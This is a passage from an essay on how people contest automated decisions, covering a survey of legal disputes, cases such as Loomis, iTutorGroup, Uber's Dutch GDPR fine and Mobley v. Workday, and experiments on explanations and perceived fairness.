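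Stewart bases his cost estimate on disputes over US credit reports. Consumers file about 8 million a year, and each costs roughly 5 to 10 dollars to handle, for a total of 40 to 80 million dollars. Automated queries might cost about as much, but case workers would cost far more. Reporting multiplicity adds a further cost, because the bank has to train several models that all meet its standards of accuracy and fairness. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the right to contest a decision may be worth little, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

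### If the evidence only has to trigger a review

The negative results about explanations concern reversing a decision. Huang and Grote's triggering standard requires evidence of only a serious possibility of error, so much weaker evidence can meet it. The applicant the model would have approved for a loan 38 marks larger can't prove that the refusal was wrong, but any sensible bank would want an employee to look at the file.

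Whether a nearby error should count depends on how much it raises the chance that the decision was wrong. If every nearby error counted, the bank would have to review practically everyone. Suppose 1 in 20 refusals is wrong overall, but 1 in 5 is wrong among people whose explanation conflicts with a sound intuition. The bank would find one mistake for every five of these files it reopened, instead of one for every twenty chosen at random. Whether five reviews are worth one corrected mistake depends on what a review costs and how much a wrongful refusal harms the person.

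Multiplicity also works better as a trigger for human review than as evidence that a decision was wrong. A conflict ratio of 0.4 can't establish that an applicant deserved the loan, but it means that the choice between equally good models could have decided her case. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that organisations involve a human in decisions about people with a high ratio. The reviewer should have information that the ten models lacked, or the review will be one more opinion based on the same data. Overruling evidence is most useful here, because an employee can ask the applicant for facts that none of the models considered.

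A low ratio should never be a reason to refuse a review. In the namesake's case, every model might have produced the same refusal, because each would have been given the same wrong file.

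## What happens when people dispute automated decisions

Someone with good evidence against a decision still needs a person or institution that has to consider it. Stewart, who proposed giving people 50 test queries on the model that rejected them, also surveyed what happened in 168 cases where people disputed automated decisions. The cases date from 2012 to 2025 and come from 19 countries, though most are from the United States.

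### Five points at which a complaint can fail

Stewart lists five barriers, each of which can stop a complaint even if the person has overcome the others. Any of them could stop the woman whose bank refused her a loan:

| Barrier | What it would mean for the loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The bank refuses her without giving a reason |
| Explanation without evidence | The bank tells her that a late payment counted against her, but she can't see the record or test what would happen without it |
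| Evidence without a forum | She can prove that the payment wasn't hers, but nobody has to hear her complaint |
| Forum without standards | An employee reviews complaints and may decide them however he likes |
| Standards without remedies | The bank admits the mistake and leaves the refusal in place |

Laws that require explanations mainly address opacity. According to Stewart, opacity was the main obstacle in only 7% of the 168 cases, compared with 75% for a lack of evidence. These figures don't show how common each barrier is overall, because people who never learn why a bank refused them rarely sue and so are mostly missing from surveys of legal cases.

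### How the survey counted

Stewart searched two legal databases, which returned about 800 results. He added enforcement actions by US agencies and cases recorded by journalists and campaign groups. A case qualified if an algorithm had played a material part in a decision against someone, and that person or a representative had formally contested it. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or court order in the person's favour, or a formal finding by a regulator.

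People had full access to evidence if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. They had partial access if they obtained only outputs or could infer a pattern from them.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
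| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Among resolved cases, 101 of 109 people or groups with some access succeeded, compared with 1 of 11 without any. The one success without access was in California, where the unemployment agency's fraud controls locked large numbers of people out of their benefits in 2021. Public anger and pressure from legislators got the lockouts reversed.

Stewart also graded the explanations that organisations gave. Among people with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% both for those with a detailed explanation and for those with none. Four people or groups had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost. Stewart concludes that being able to check a decision matters far more than what the organisation says about it.

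The figures fit that conclusion but support it only weakly. Nearly everyone with access won, so a good explanation had little room to improve their chances, and four cases are very few. The survey also covers only cases where someone had already complained, so it can't show how often an explanation made someone suspicious in the first place.

### Why access need not be the cause

Stewart says the survey doesn't show that access to evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. People who obtain the evidence and find nothing may give up before there is a result to record. Companies sometimes settle because disclosure would embarrass them. A strong case may persuade a judge both to order disclosure and to rule for the plaintiff.

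In American courts, losing early can also cause a lack of access, because plaintiffs usually get a company's documents through *discovery*, a stage that most cases reach only if the judge has refused to dismiss them. Suppose 100 people sue over automated decisions. Judges dismiss 20 of the cases because the plaintiffs had signed contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. The other 80 reach discovery, and 72 of those settle because the companies want to avoid a trial. In a survey of these cases, nobody would have succeeded without access and 90% would have succeeded with it, even if the documents had contained nothing useful.

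Stewart's case list includes disputes of this kind. It lists 13 disputes that failed without access, three more than the table of results. In three of the 13, courts held Uber or Lyft drivers to their arbitration agreements. Two more were complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which took no action. These people may have lacked evidence too, but the lack of a forum stopped them.

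In other cases, people sued for access itself. CK, the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, did so, and Stewart records her as having had full access. The same applies to a New Jersey case in which a court ordered the disclosure of source code for DNA analysis software. Winning such a case means gaining access, so these cases are bound to strengthen the correlation.

The coding rules strengthen it further. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that the system was biased. But a plaintiff with a specific claim has a better case, whatever documents she has seen.

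Stewart did all the coding alone. Two weeks later, Stewart recoded 50 of the cases and assigned 47 of them the same level of access as before. This shows that Stewart applied the coding rules consistently, but a second person might have read them differently.

The six failures with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms, such as *Gonzalez v. Google*. Stewart uses them to argue that evidence is useless where the law protects the defendant, as Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. But the courts rejected these lawsuits at the outset, based on the plaintiffs' own descriptions of the algorithms, so it is doubtful that the plaintiffs had full access. Recoding them as cases without access would strengthen the correlation, but it would also make it clearer that an early defeat can explain it.

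### Scores that nobody could check

Individual disputes are more informative than the totals because we can examine what information decided them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. It rated his risk as high, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score, and therefore couldn't challenge it, because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

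The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal record used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required sentencing reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, including one that the formula is secret.

Stewart attributes the defeat to Loomis's inability to verify his score or compare himself with other defendants. The court thought that checking the inputs was enough, but that only helps when an entry is wrong, like the late payment on the loan applicant's file. It doesn't help someone whose score gives too much weight to correct answers.

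Loomis's dispute involved no computed explanation, and one would have helped him only in part. He could have learned from SHAP values which answers raised his score, but not whether people who give those answers reoffend more often, which he needed to know to dispute the weights.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, did better with a similar complaint. Their school district could dismiss teachers for low scores, which the software company SAS calculated by comparing pupils' test results with a statistical model's predictions. SAS kept the details secret, so the teachers couldn't recalculate their scores, and the district didn't check them. Even a known error might go uncorrected, because changing one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

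In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process. The district settled a few months later and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers while nobody could verify them. The teachers never had to prove that a particular score was wrong. They won because they couldn't check the scores, although in Stewart's figures being unable to check is associated with losing. The Houston case isn't in the survey, and adding it would raise the number of successes among cases without access from one to two.

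The two courts were answering different questions, because in Wisconsin a judge made the decision and the score was one of several considerations, while in Houston a low score alone could cost a teacher her job. Being able to check the score matters more when a person has less else to dispute.

Disclosing how a decision was made can help people dispute it, as a case from Idaho shows. The state used a formula to set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many of their budgets fell, and the notices they received didn't include the reason. The state refused to release the formula, on the grounds that it was a trade secret, until a court ordered it to. In 2016, a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state's method violated due process.

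According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, the state threw out about two-thirds of its past records because of errors and derived the formula from the rest. An explanation of one person's budget could not have revealed this. Even if it correctly showed that the formula deducted a certain amount because she lived with her family, she would not have known that the amount came from a small and possibly unrepresentative set of records. The plaintiffs needed the kind of file that regulators get, and experts to read it.

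### An applicant who applied twice

iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors to teach online, used software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, sued the company in 2022. According to its complaint, one applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected. She then applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview. In 2023 it agreed to pay 365,000 dollars to more than 200 rejected applicants, without admitting wrongdoing.

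Stewart credits the outcome to patterns in the company's decisions about many applicants. Those patterns would have helped the EEOC show how many people the rule had affected. But the applicant discovered the rule herself by applying twice, a what-if query that in effect produced a counterfactual explanation about her age. A recourse tool would not have given her this explanation, because it holds age fixed.

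The method worked because she suspected the right feature, the rule was simple, and she could apply again with little trouble. Few people are in that position. A loan applicant who gave a bank a false date of birth or income could be committing fraud, and a lender may record each application in a way that affects the next one. A legal right to query the model would let people run the same test without pretending to be somebody else.

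### Drivers blocked by software

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically blocking drivers' accounts, which cut off their income from Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's official notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low.

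The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. CNIL, the French authority, received the complaints in 2020 and worked with its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

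The authority decided the case on the fact that no human intervened in the deactivations. That made them fully automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. An attribution for each driver's fraud score would have been irrelevant, because the authority didn't have to determine whether any particular driver had committed fraud or why the software had flagged him.

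For the same reason, the decision only partly vindicates a wrongly accused driver. It establishes that a person should have looked at his case, but not what that person should have concluded. Such a fine also goes to the state, so a driver who wants compensation has to bring his own claim.

Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company maintains its policies include human review. In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 in favour of several drivers whom Uber had blocked for suspected fraud, because it considered the role of Uber's staff little more than symbolic.

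### A pending case about hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* will test how much a rejected job applicant can find out from a company that sells software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them without explanation. One of his better pieces of evidence was a rejection email that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

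Mobley and others now allege that Workday's screening tools are more likely to reject people who are African American, over forty or disabled. To prove this, they need to compare how the tools treat different groups. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a summary by lawyers who advise employers, report how the court ruled on their requests on 29 May 2026:

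| What the plaintiffs asked for | Ruling | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Data from Workday's own tests for bias | Refused | Workday's lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it |
| Records of people who applied to Workday's customers | Refused | Workday has no legal right to obtain the records from its customers on demand |
| Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce | Granted | Workday uses the same tools, so the reports bear on whether it knew of differences between groups |

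The plaintiffs argued that Workday gave up the privilege by advertising its bias tests in a fact sheet. The judge disagreed, because mentioning the tests doesn't reveal their results. A company can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who say they were victims of bias. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests.

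The records held by Workday's customers, the employers, may be more important. Some employers that received demands for these records told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The judge encouraged the parties to work this out themselves. For now, Workday and its customers can each say the other should supply the evidence.

People also don't always use the evidence they are entitled to. In an order available from Justia, the court observed that the plaintiffs' lawyers appeared not to have downloaded whole volumes of Workday's documents for months after receiving them. In a survey, the plaintiffs would count as having access from the day the documents arrived.

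The case is still far from a verdict. In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed, as well as a claim by a woman who alleges that the tools screened her out because of asthma and past cancer. The judge dismissed one claim about race and another that treated Workday as an employer, HR Dive reported. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its customers control their own hiring. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that lets job applicants bring claims of unintended age discrimination.

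### What makes people feel fairly treated

Court records contain little about the many people who accept a decision without complaint. Researchers have studied these people by describing a decision to volunteers and asking how fair it seems. Yurrita Semperena's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), brings together several studies of this kind.

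An online experiment with 267 participants used descriptions of loan decisions that varied in whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the software, and whether the applicant could appeal. Participants rated *informational fairness* (whether the applicant was told enough) and *procedural fairness* (whether the process itself was fair). Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness, and the possibility of appeal improved ratings of procedural fairness. Both ratings contributed to how fair people found the process overall. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

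That last result seemed odd, because human intervention is one of the main safeguards in the GDPR. Yurrita Semperena therefore studied human intervention more closely, using the case of a city that detects illegal holiday rentals with software. In 21 interviews, people's views depended on who the human decision-maker was, what type of model the city used and where its data came from. A follow-up experiment with 223 participants confirmed that human intervention could make a process seem fairer. The dissertation recommends that human intervention be understood to include the people who choose the data and build the model, as well as the official who makes the final decision.

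In another interview study in the dissertation, also about holiday rentals, participants described what they would need in order to contest a decision. They wanted to work with the officials involved to establish what had happened, rather than alone with a document, and they expected to need support from other people. They also saw responsibility as shared among several parties. Research on explanation methods is usually based on a different picture, in which one person receives one explanation and acts on it.

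The loan experiment measured how people judged a process, and its participants had not lost a loan themselves. More importantly, a fairness rating can't show whether people can tell a wrong decision from a right one. An explanation might even make them worse at it. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and tries out three letters:

| Letter | Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | Complaints from the 100 wrongly refused | Complaints from the 900 rightly refused |
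|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | 2 | 20 | 180 |
| A plausible reason | 4 | 10 | 90 |
| The reason and the data on file | 3 | 60 | 90 |

The second letter gets the best rating, but half as many mistakes are discovered as when the bank gives no reason. The letter only makes readers calmer, whether or not the bank was right about them. With the third letter, 60 of the 150 complaints (40%) are justified, compared with 10% for the other two. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a study has to compare how people respond to right and wrong decisions.

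### What helps people find a wrong decision

A few experiments make that comparison, mostly with people who judge or use a system rather than people subject to its decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants were asked to identify people's occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI recommendation. Some also saw which words had influenced the recommendation.

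The highlighted words changed how fair participants thought the system was and whether they followed it, but didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants overrode the system more often when the words were related to gender, which happened to correct some recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. They tended to follow it when the words seemed relevant to the job, even when it made stereotyped mistakes. People would therefore probably accept a discriminatory model's recommendations if its explanations mentioned only features that seemed relevant to the job.

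Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) had more encouraging results for one kind of explanation in an earlier experiment, *Explaining Models*. They showed about 160 people predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Telling participants whether a prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of another race helped them notice unfairness in individual cases, while descriptions of the model as a whole were better suited to problems that affected everyone.

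The results are compatible. An explanation that shows directly whether race changed a decision helps people recognise discrimination, while a list of influential words leaves them to guess. The applicant to iTutorGroup directly tested whether her age had changed the decision and found that it had.

### Where the cases and the experiments differ

Both the cases and the experiments show that people need help disputing decisions. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme collected the French drivers' complaints, civil liberties lawyers represented the people in Idaho, and a federal agency sued iTutorGroup. In Stewart's survey, government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases. Yurrita Semperena's interviewees expected to need such support even though they had no dispute yet. The cases and experiments also suggest that a way to appeal matters in its own right. It makes a process seem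 fairer, and drivers who had no way to appeal and were bound by arbitration agreements lost in court.

In the loan experiment, an explanation made the process seem fairer, but attributions and computer-generated counterfactuals played no part in the disputes. Those depended instead on a disclosed formula, a second application, the absence of a human, or the fact that nobody could check a score. This may be partly because several of the disputes began before companies commonly used such methods. Another possible reason is that people who find an explanation convincing don't usually go to court, so an explanation can have a large effect on how people feel without appearing in the case law.

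Human oversight of the software made no detectable difference to how fair volunteers found the loan decision, yet Uber received one of the largest fines under the GDPR because it lacked human involvement. The law may be protecting human review that people don't value until they need it. A driver with no one to call about a false accusation of fraud will probably care more about it than a volunteer reading about somebody else's loan.

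A better experiment would plant faults, as research on debugging does. It could give volunteers their own realistic loan files, plant a mistake in some of them, and vary what comes with the refusal: an attribution, a counterfactual, the data on file or ten what-if queries. The researchers could count how many mistakes people found and how many correct refusals they disputed. The data on file would probably help the loan applicant most. An applicant like Mobley, whose own file may be correct, might need other people's results to compare with his own, whichever of the four he received.
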